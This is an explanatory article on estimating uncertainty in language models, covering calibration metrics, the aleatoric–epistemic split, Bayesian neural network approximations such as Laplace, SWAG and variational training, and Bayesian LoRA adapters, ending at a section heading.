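# Bayesian neural networks and single-model uncertainty prediction: how they work and why they are hard to use in deployed language models

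## What uncertainty means for a language model and how estimates are scored

A neural network returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, so that a person can check the doubtful ones or a program can withhold them. One approach is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of a single value for each. It measures uncertainty by how much its predictions vary across different weight settings. Another approach uses a single deterministic model, which has fixed weights and produces its estimate in one pass, either from its output layer or through a secondary predictor trained for the purpose.

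Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A large language model writes text of any length, and it already computes a probability for each token it writes.

### Token probabilities and right answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model produces each token. The model turns the prompt's tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. A last linear layer then produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random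 draw, and the model appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

On a multiple-choice test the answer is a single token, A to D, and the probability the model assigns to that token is roughly what a user wants. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) found that the top option's probability separated right from wrong answers well on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and did so better in more capable models. When the models had to write out their answers without seeing any options, a likelihood score adjusted for length generally failed to predict which answers were right, and it did no better in more capable models.

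Paraphrase is one reason the probability of a string can understate the probability of its meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those strings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability that the answer means Paris is 0.9, though no single string has a probability above 0.5. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and nobody can list them all.

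An answer's length also affects its probability. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so three tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.73 and ten come to 0.35. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $p(a \mid x)^{1/n}$, which gives 0.9 in both cases. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' factual knowledge back to their training data, uses this formula to correct for length. The formula doesn't correct for paraphrase, so even between two answers of equal length, the score partly reflects how natural the wording is. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced multiple-choice options with their likeliest paraphrases, and the log-likelihood of wrong options rose about as much as that of right ones (1.79 for wrong options and 1.50 for right ones, in a one-billion-parameter model on easy English science questions).

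Sequence probability still gives some indication of whether an answer is right. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. They found that across questions in the same dataset, answers with higher probability were more often right, most clearly in mathematics. Among several answers to the same question, the relation was weak or absent. Sequence probability can therefore help decide which questions to send to a human, but it is a poor guide for choosing between drafts of the same answer.

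Sampling avoids the paraphrase problem. Nakkiran and colleagues drew many answers to each question, used a second language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, and took the share of the most common form as the confidence. For models that had only been pretrained, this confidence closely matched accuracy, so about 70 percent of answers were right on questions with 70 percent confidence. They attribute the match to the training loss, because a consistently overconfident model could lower its loss with a simple correction that pretraining should already have made. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the match, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. The models that companies offer to the public have usually been tuned this way and often reason step by step, so this calibration is least dependable in the models people use.

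A model can also assign high probability to a clearly wrong answer. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, but the model answered "No" with a likelihood of 92 percent. Sampling again from the same prompt tends to produce the same wrong answer.

### Two coins

Suppose two coins each have an unknown chance $p$ of landing heads, and before any toss every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). Coin A then lands heads once and tails once, and coin B lands heads 100 times and tails 100 times. Bayes' rule gives $p$ a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one, which is Beta(2,2) for coin A and Beta(101,101) for coin B.

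Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, so the forecast for the next toss is the same for both coins, but coin A's distribution is much wider. The variance of Beta($a$,$a$) is $1/(4(2a+1))$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 for coin A and 0.035 for coin B. With 95 percent probability, coin A's true chance of heads lies between 0.09 and 0.91, and coin B's between 0.43 and 0.57. One more head would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 for coin A, but only to 0.502 for coin B.

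Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows $p$ exactly, and it makes up nearly all the uncertainty about coin B. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about $p$ itself. Coin A has a lot of it, and more tosses would reduce it. The 50–50 split over heads and tails is a first-order distribution, which is a distribution over outcomes. The Beta curve is a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible first-order distributions, and its width reflects the epistemic uncertainty. With more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta.

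A language model's softmax output is first-order, meaning that it gives one set of probabilities and no measure of how uncertain those probabilities are. A model asked to name one chamber of the US Congress might give the Senate and the House a probability of 0.5 each, and either answer would be right. It might give the same split when asked which of two villages has the older church, because its training data hardly mention them. Only the second answer needs checking, but the probabilities don't show this because they are the same in both cases. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and the seventh decimal of the square root of 2 as an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. GPT-4o mini answered 6 for that digit, but the correct digit is 5.

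Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the model class and the input features. For example, if a camera recorded how each coin left the thumb, a model could learn to predict some of what would otherwise count as chance in a toss. The two kinds are even harder to separate in open-ended text, since vague prompts, random decoding and multiple valid answers all affect the same measured signal. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, therefore treat the distinction as "an approximate analytical lens". That seems right to me for working with language models, though the coin example shows that the underlying difference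 is real.

### How researchers score an estimate

Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 and 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6 and 60 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on the choice of bins. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy yields an ECE of zero.

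AUROC fills this gap by measuring the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. If the wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.3 and the right ones score 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The constant score from the last paragraph gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence doesn't change it but may make calibration much worse. Papers on out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) also report AUROC, but they use it to measure how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A high AUROC on that task doesn't imply a high AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

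Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. If a model forecasts a 0.9 chance that an answer is right, the loss is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9.

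Temperature scaling is the least demanding way to improve calibration. Engineers take a finished model and use held-out questions with known answers to find the single number $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood when all logits are divided by it before the softmax. They then use that $T$ for all later predictions. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the leading option a probability of 0.88. With $T = 2$, they become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The ranking of the options doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg rate temperature scaling a strong baseline on familiar data, but add that the corrected confidence can still be badly wrong once the data change. It also cannot distinguish the two coins, because a 50–50 forecast has equal logits, which stay equal whatever the value of $T$.

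### Four families of methods

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods for estimating uncertainty by how many networks they use and whether those networks behave randomly. A shortened version of its comparison follows.

| Family | Source of the estimate | Networks trained | Passes per prediction | Changes to an existing network |
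|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | Weights drawn from a distribution | One | Several | Yes |
| Single deterministic models | One pass, sometimes with an added component | One | One | Depends on the method |
| Ensembles | Disagreement among separate networks | Several | Several | Yes, repeated training |
| Test-time augmentation | Altered copies of the input | One | Several | No |

Gao and colleagues' method is similar to test-time augmentation. They reworded the Jay-Z question four times, and GPT-3 answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, each time with a likelihood of at least 83 percent. This instability was not apparent from the original 92 percent.

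Methods for estimating uncertainty from a single deterministic model are either internal or external. Internal methods train the network to output its uncertainty, for instance as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. External methods add a component to a finished network without changing its predictions. A probe is an external method. In one design that Kapoor and colleagues tested, a small network takes the last-layer features of a frozen language model as input and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

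The families partly overlap. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) counts ensembles as Bayesian methods because they also approximate a distribution over weights. It also describes late branching, a way to build ensembles that takes less compute. Several models continue training from a shared starting point, each on differently ordered data. For language models, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) replaces test-time augmentation with a family of consensus-based methods, which compare several sampled answers.

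### The claim that the methods are impractical

Several surveys hold that Bayesian neural networks and some single deterministic models are unsuitable for large language models. Abbasli and colleagues classify Bayesian neural networks as inapplicable at that scale, and Shorinwa and colleagues cite "prohibitive computational costs". Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, point to billions of parameters, private training data and models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. These three obstacles affect different methods.

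The methods alter the base model, the pretrained language model whose answers need an uncertainty estimate. Abbasli and colleagues note that Bayesian networks require access to the network's internal state and change its training. Prior networks, an internal method that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, do the same. A developer who has already tested a model has good reason not to change its weights. But the change can be small. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 8, the rank Kapoor and colleagues used, has 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. *The Origins of Stochasticity* lists Bayesian methods that need only fine-tuning, including one built on LoRA, and others that developers can apply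 after training.

The objection that these methods take too much compute applies mainly to Bayesian networks, which need several passes for each prediction where a single deterministic model needs one. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of sampling-based Bayesian deep learning, responds that any organisation able to train a model the size of GPT-5 can also afford to store several copies of its weights. However, every copy in use also has to process the text, which takes compute as well as storage, and the paper concedes that the benefits for open-ended writing are still unclear.

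Training a secondary predictor to output epistemic uncertainty would require examples that pair each input with the correct amount, but such labels are missing. Gawlikowski and colleagues observe that the different uncertainties behind a prediction are mostly unknown. A record of coin tosses, for example, contains heads and tails but not uncertainty values such as 0.22 or 0.035. Developers can train on a substitute, most simply whether each answer was right, but a forecast of heads can have the same 50% chance of being right for coin A and coin B even when their epistemic uncertainty differs.

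## How Bayesian neural networks turn uncertain weights into uncertain predictions

The two coins' Beta curves got their widths from the tosses and a prior, and nobody had to supply examples labelled with the correct uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to its weights. Its designer chooses a prior $p(w)$, which says how plausible each weight setting is before training and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights that takes the training data into account:

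$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

Ordinary training looks for one good setting. As Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, point out, finding the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A Bayesian network also keeps the other settings that fit the data, and it predicts by averaging over them:

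$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim p(w \mid D).$$

This is the predictive integral, and its value is the Bayesian model average. If only two weight settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the first gave an answer a probability of 0.9 while the second gave it 0.2, the average would be (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.725.

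For the coins, Bayes' rule had a simple solution because there was one unknown and the product of prior and likelihood was a known curve. A network has many weights that act through nonlinear layers, and no formula gives the integral. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible, since ten values for each of 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ networks, and language models have billions of weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent orderings. The sum on the right of the formula avoids the integral but requires drawing weights from the posterior, and every practical method is a way of doing this approximately.

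### Splitting the entropy

With several draws in hand, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is through entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a remainder called mutual information:

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

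Researchers interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four draws of the weights give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each draw has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected entropy is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is the remaining 0.53 bits. If all four draws give 0.5 instead, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the expected entropy is now 1 bit and the mutual information is zero because the draws agree.

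Real networks do produce the first pattern. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found test images for which the probability of the true label moved between nearly 1 and nearly 0 across successive draws. Mutual information is also higher for coin A (0.16 bits) than for coin B (0.004 bits), as it should be.

The labels on the two terms are less reliable than the arithmetic. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention. The coins also show that the term meant to measure only chance reflects some ignorance as well. Coin A's expected entropy is 0.84 bits, but that number is an average over every value its chance of heads might take. If the true chance were 0.9, the real aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.47 bits.

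Mutual information also measures disagreement among the draws more than it measures ignorance. For an untossed coin, with every chance of heads equally plausible, it is 0.28 bits. For the four draws at 0.9 and 0.1 it was 0.53 bits, although they describe someone who already knows that the coin is heavily biased one way or the other. If every draw makes the same mistake, the mutual information is zero.

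How much the split helps depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at withholding predictions that were likely to be wrong, using total uncertainty to rank the images. Ensembles of separately trained networks clearly beat the single network at recognising images from unrelated datasets, using epistemic uncertainty for the ranking. In a language model, the same formula applies to each next token, so disagreement over wording counts too. If two draws begin an answer with "Paris" and "It's", they count as disagreeing even when both name Paris as the capital of France.

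### Five ways to approximate the posterior

**Bayes by Backprop**, the method of Blundell and colleagues, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts it until it lies as close to the posterior as possible. This approach is called variational inference. Here $q$ is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance between $q$ and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute that distance directly, because it involves $p(D)$, but it appears in an identity:

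$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w))}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound lowers the distance to the posterior by the same amount. A computer can estimate both terms of the bound. The expected log-likelihood favors weights that explain the data, and the KL term penalizes moving away from the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight whose distribution matches the prior has no penalty, while one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of 1.93 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Training narrows a weight's distribution only where the gain in fit outweighs the increase in the KL term, so the distribution of a weight that doesn't affect the fit stays wide.

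Each training step draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ for every weight and sets $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. It then runs the network with those weights, computes the usual gradients, and rescales them to update $\mu$ and $\sigma$. At prediction time, the program draws fresh weights several times and averages the outputs. The network keeps the same layers, but it stores two numbers per weight and is trained with the new loss from the start.

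**Monte Carlo dropout** relies on dropout, a technique already used to train some networks, which sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input several times with different random masks, and treats the results as draws from a posterior. The method stores only the ordinary weights. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as variational inference with a mixture of two very narrow Gaussians. In effect, each weight is either at its learned value or at zero.

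The developer picks the dropout rate, which sets how random the masks are. With a fixed rate, the masks are as random after 200 coin tosses as after two, whereas the Beta curve narrowed as tosses accumulated. The network must also have learned to work with missing units. Google pretrained its 2022 language model PaLM without dropout, and random masks would damage a model with that history in a way its training hadn't prepared it for. Outsiders often can't check how a company trained a closed model, so they can't safely assume that the method is available for a current one.

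**The Laplace approximation** starts from a trained network. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian centered on the trained weights and gets its width from the curvature of the loss there. If a small change in a weight makes the loss much worse, the data determine that weight well. A curvature of 100 (measured on the negative log posterior) gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. The method stores the trained weights and the curvature $H$, which is usually simplified.

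One can then sample weights from this Gaussian, but many versions instead replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights $w^*$. The output then also has a Gaussian distribution, with variance $J H^{-1} J^\top$, where $J$ holds the output's sensitivity to each weight. With a sensitivity of 2, the two weights above would give output standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. According to *Position*, linearising also reduces the sampled version's tendency to be underconfident.

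The Laplace approximation adds no computation during training, and *Position* estimates that the work afterward takes as much computation as a few epochs, or passes over the training data. That is a small addition for an image classifier that has trained for 200 epochs. But a language model has seen most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so a few more passes would take about as much computation as pretraining did. Its developers would have to estimate the curvature from a sample of the text.

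**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) estimates the width of the weight distribution from the path the weights take during training. Near the end of training, the random choice of examples keeps the weights moving around a good solution. SWAG changes the learning-rate schedule to keep them moving, and records a running mean of each weight and of its square, which together give a variance. If a weight passes through 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, its mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is about 0.16. SWAG also keeps a few recent snapshots to preserve some of the correlations between weights. To make predictions, it draws weights from the resulting Gaussian. It takes little more compute than normal training, but it requires an extra stretch of training on the full model. SWAG and Laplace both describe the area around a single peak, as *Position* notes, so they miss different solutions elsewhere.

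**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** replaces ordinary training and assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. The program gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two posterior densities, so the unknown $p(D)$ cancels. Given enough time, the accepted positions are draws from the true posterior. Each draw is a complete network that the method has to store. Every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set, since estimates from small batches would bias the result.

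### Storage for eight billion weights

A Gaussian over several weights needs a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which describes how much each weight can vary and which weights vary together. For 8 billion weights, the matrix has $N(N+1)/2$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{19}$, distinct entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 64 exabytes, 4 billion times the size of the model. Even for the last layer alone, the full matrix is too large to be practical. A layer that connects 4,096 features to 128,000 tokens has about 524 million weights, so its matrix would have about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ distinct entries.

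The standard remedy is to keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which holds one variance per weight. This doubles the storage from 8 to 16 billion numbers, or from 16 to 32 gigabytes, which current hardware can hold.

| Method | Starting point | Numbers stored for 8 billion weights | What varies between predictions | Change to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Data and a prior | 16 billion | Weights drawn from Gaussians | New loss from the start |
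| Monte Carlo dropout | Network trained with dropout | 8 billion | Random masks | None if dropout was already there |
| Laplace, diagonal | Finished network and data | 16 billion | Weights drawn from a Gaussian, or nothing if linearised | None |
| SWAG | Network late in training | 16 billion, plus 8 billion per snapshot kept | Weights drawn from a Gaussian | Extra steps with a different learning rate |
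| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Data and a prior | 8 billion per draw | Stored networks | Replaces ordinary training |

A diagonal matrix discards all correlations between weights. Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights and that its output on familiar inputs depends only on their sum, $w_1 + w_2$. The data constrain the sum to within a standard deviation of 0.1 but barely constrain the difference, $w_1 - w_2$, which has a standard deviation of 2. Each weight alone then has a standard deviation of about 1, and the two are almost perfectly anticorrelated.

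Variational inference with independent Gaussians can't represent this. It gives each weight the standard deviation it would have if the other were held fixed, which is about 0.1. The sum and the difference of the weights then both have a standard deviation of 0.14, but the correct values are 0.1 for the sum and 2 for the difference. The method would therefore greatly underestimate the epistemic uncertainty for an unfamiliar input whose output depends on the difference, and such inputs are the main reason to estimate that uncertainty.

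The damage in real networks is harder to calculate, but researchers have long suspected it. The thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty* recounts that the 1993 independent approximation could work quite badly in practice. A 1998 version with full covariances did better, but its computational requirements grew with the square of the number of weights. Later methods returned to the independent approximation because nothing else fitted into memory.

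### Tests against the true posterior

By 2020 these approximations had been competing on benchmarks for years, with little evidence about how the real posterior would do. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tried to find out. They noted that no company had publicly reported using a Bayesian neural network in production, and suspected that the posterior itself might be at fault. To test this they raised it to a power:

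$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the true posterior. A lower temperature makes it narrower, as if each training example had occurred $1/T$ times. Temperature scaling is a different method, which doesn't change the weights. At a temperature of 0.1, coin A's one head and one tail count as ten of each, and the standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Under Bayes' rule this is an error, because only two of those twenty tosses were observed.

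Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights with a method related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that needs less computation and uses small batches of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the true posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The Bayesian average predicted better than the single network at temperatures below about 0.1, and still did at 0.0001. On IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The improvement at low temperatures became known as the cold posterior effect. The team then found that many earlier papers had already used low temperatures or a reduced KL term, usually without much comment. In one of them, a programming mistake had caused the low temperature.

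Izmailov and colleagues answered a year later with far more computing power. They ran full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips, though they never proposed it as a practical method. On CIFAR-10, each draw took 70,248 steps, and every step computed a gradient over all 40,960 training images, so three runs of 290 draws required about 61 million passes over the data. They kept 720 draws. Storing that many draws of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 11.5 terabytes, in addition to the computation needed to produce them.

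At a temperature of 1, this posterior beat both a single network and an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10, in accuracy and in likelihood. It also did best at that temperature on the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the earlier result mainly to data augmentation, which means training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. Augmentation changes how much evidence the data contain, and the standard likelihood ignores this. When they switched it off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence for their explanation on images, but the explanation is less convincing for the film reviews, which contain no images to augment and on which the two teams used different samplers.

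The good results held only for test data similar to the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average performed worst of the methods they compared, and under heavy corruption it performed worse than even a single ordinary network. Lower temperatures improved its results on the corrupted images. It was slightly better than an ensemble at detecting images from other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 for photographs of house numbers, but a specialised detector reached 0.991. So even a nearly exact posterior, which takes too much computation for practical use, doesn't guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

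More recent experiments suggest that the cold posterior effect depends heavily on the approximation used. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven methods under four priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The prior made little difference. Methods with independent Gaussians showed a strong cold posterior effect and performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. Results for the Laplace approximation were mixed. Groups of networks that repel one another during training, which are close to ensembles, depended less on temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training.

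Cheng and colleagues point to a possible cause in earlier work by Odgers, which showed that independent Gaussians can overestimate the variance of predictions and that cooling compensates. This happens in the two-weight model, where a temperature of 0.5 lowers the standard deviation of the sum from 0.14 to the correct 0.10. But it also lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 0.10, even further from the correct value of 2. A temperature tuned on familiar data can therefore improve scores on that data while making the estimates worse for unfamiliar inputs. Tuning the temperature also weakens the theoretical case for the method, because the width of the posterior then depends on a validation set as well as Bayes' rule.

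Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, compared most of the methods that need less computation on a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how well each method separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 91.9 | 0.040 | 0.867 |
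| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | 0.053 | 0.870 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 91.5 | 0.033 | 0.869 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9 | 0.008 | 0.880 |
| SWAG | 92.5 | 0.024 | 0.889 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.008 | 0.892 |

Bayes by Backprop had worse accuracy and calibration than ordinary training. The other methods improved calibration, two of them by a factor of five. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number and might have achieved much of that improvement. Temperature scaling is less likely to match the gains on unfamiliar images, but those are at most 0.025. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had the highest accuracy of the established methods, at 93.6 percent, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014.

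### Variational pretraining of language models

Shen and colleagues introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), the method in the last row of the table, and used it to train language models from scratch. Like Bayes by Backprop, it fits an independent Gaussian to each weight by optimising a variational objective, but it finds the variances differently.

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, already keeps an extra number for each weight to set the size of its steps. IVON replaces that number with an estimate $h$ of the loss curvature. At each step it draws weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, computes the gradient $g$ there, and uses $g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$ as a noisy measurement of the curvature. If the gradient tends to rise as a weight moves above its mean, the loss curves upwards. The running average of these measurements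 is $h$, which sets both the step size and the variance, $\sigma^2 = 1/(\lambda(h + \delta))$, where $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. Because the variance is a by-product of optimisation, training takes almost the same amount of compute as with Adam.

Shen and colleagues trained three models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. They compared IVON with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and lower values are better.

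| Model size | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million weights | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million weights | 13.0 | 12.6 |

These runs show that language models can be trained variationally. IVON's advantage over AdamW is small, about 0.03 nats per token for the largest model, and part of it may come from tuning, because Shen and colleagues searched for good IVON settings on a smaller model but took the AdamW settings from earlier work. Averaging over draws from the posterior lowered the perplexity further only with more than eight draws, each of which needs its own pass through the model.

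Perplexity is also a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. A model can predict web text slightly better without its draws disagreeing more on questions it gets wrong, which is the signal a user would need. IVON's Gaussians are also independent, so they have the same two-weight problem. The best evidence in their favour is that an earlier version of IVON, using a mixture of several separately trained Gaussians, won both tracks of a 2021 competition. The competition scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs.

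The largest of these language models has about a tenth as many weights as an 8-billion-weight model, which is small by current standards. More recent work has tended to start from networks that are already trained. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* fits independent Gaussians to an image model with 305 million weights, and centres the prior on publicly available pretrained weights because training such a network from scratch is very difficult. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) applies IVON to reinforcement learning, where random variation in the weights helps a language model try different solutions. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) leaves the 3 billion weights of a Llama model unchanged and uses IVON only on the small adapter matrices added to them.

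## Bayesian adapters for language models

Bayesian methods suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, as Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argued in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. Pretrained language models are reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning tends to make them overconfident. Fine-tuning data are also scarce, which leaves more uncertainty about the weights, and fine-tuning takes little computation, which leaves room for the extra computation Bayesian methods need. LoRA also reduces the number of weights whose uncertainty must be estimated. A rank-8 adapter on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model has about 6 million trainable weights, less than 0.1 percent of the total.

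A Bayesian adapter puts the posterior on those weights alone. The training data $D$ in Bayes' rule are now the fine-tuning examples, and the pretrained matrix $W_0$ is the same in every draw. In the most common design only the adapter matrix $A$ is random:

$$W_s = W_0 + B\,(A_{\text{mean}} + A_{\text{sd}} \odot \epsilon_s).$$

Here $A_{\text{mean}}$ and $A_{\text{sd}}$ hold a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $A$, $\epsilon_s$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a rank-1 adapter acts on a single weight of 0.50, with $B = 2$, a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise of +1 gives a sampled weight of 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.80, and noise of −1 gives 0.60. The prediction is again an average over several draws.

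Because all the noise passes through $B$, one random number moves many weights together. This partly solves the two-weight problem, in which the data fixed the sum of two weights but not their difference. If both weights multiply the same input and $B$ has the entries 1 and −1 for them, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves them by equal and opposite amounts. The sum stays fixed and the difference has a standard deviation of 2, which independent Gaussians on the two weights couldn't represent. However, the sampled weights have zero variance in every direction outside the few that $B$ contains.

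### Four methods and some newer variants

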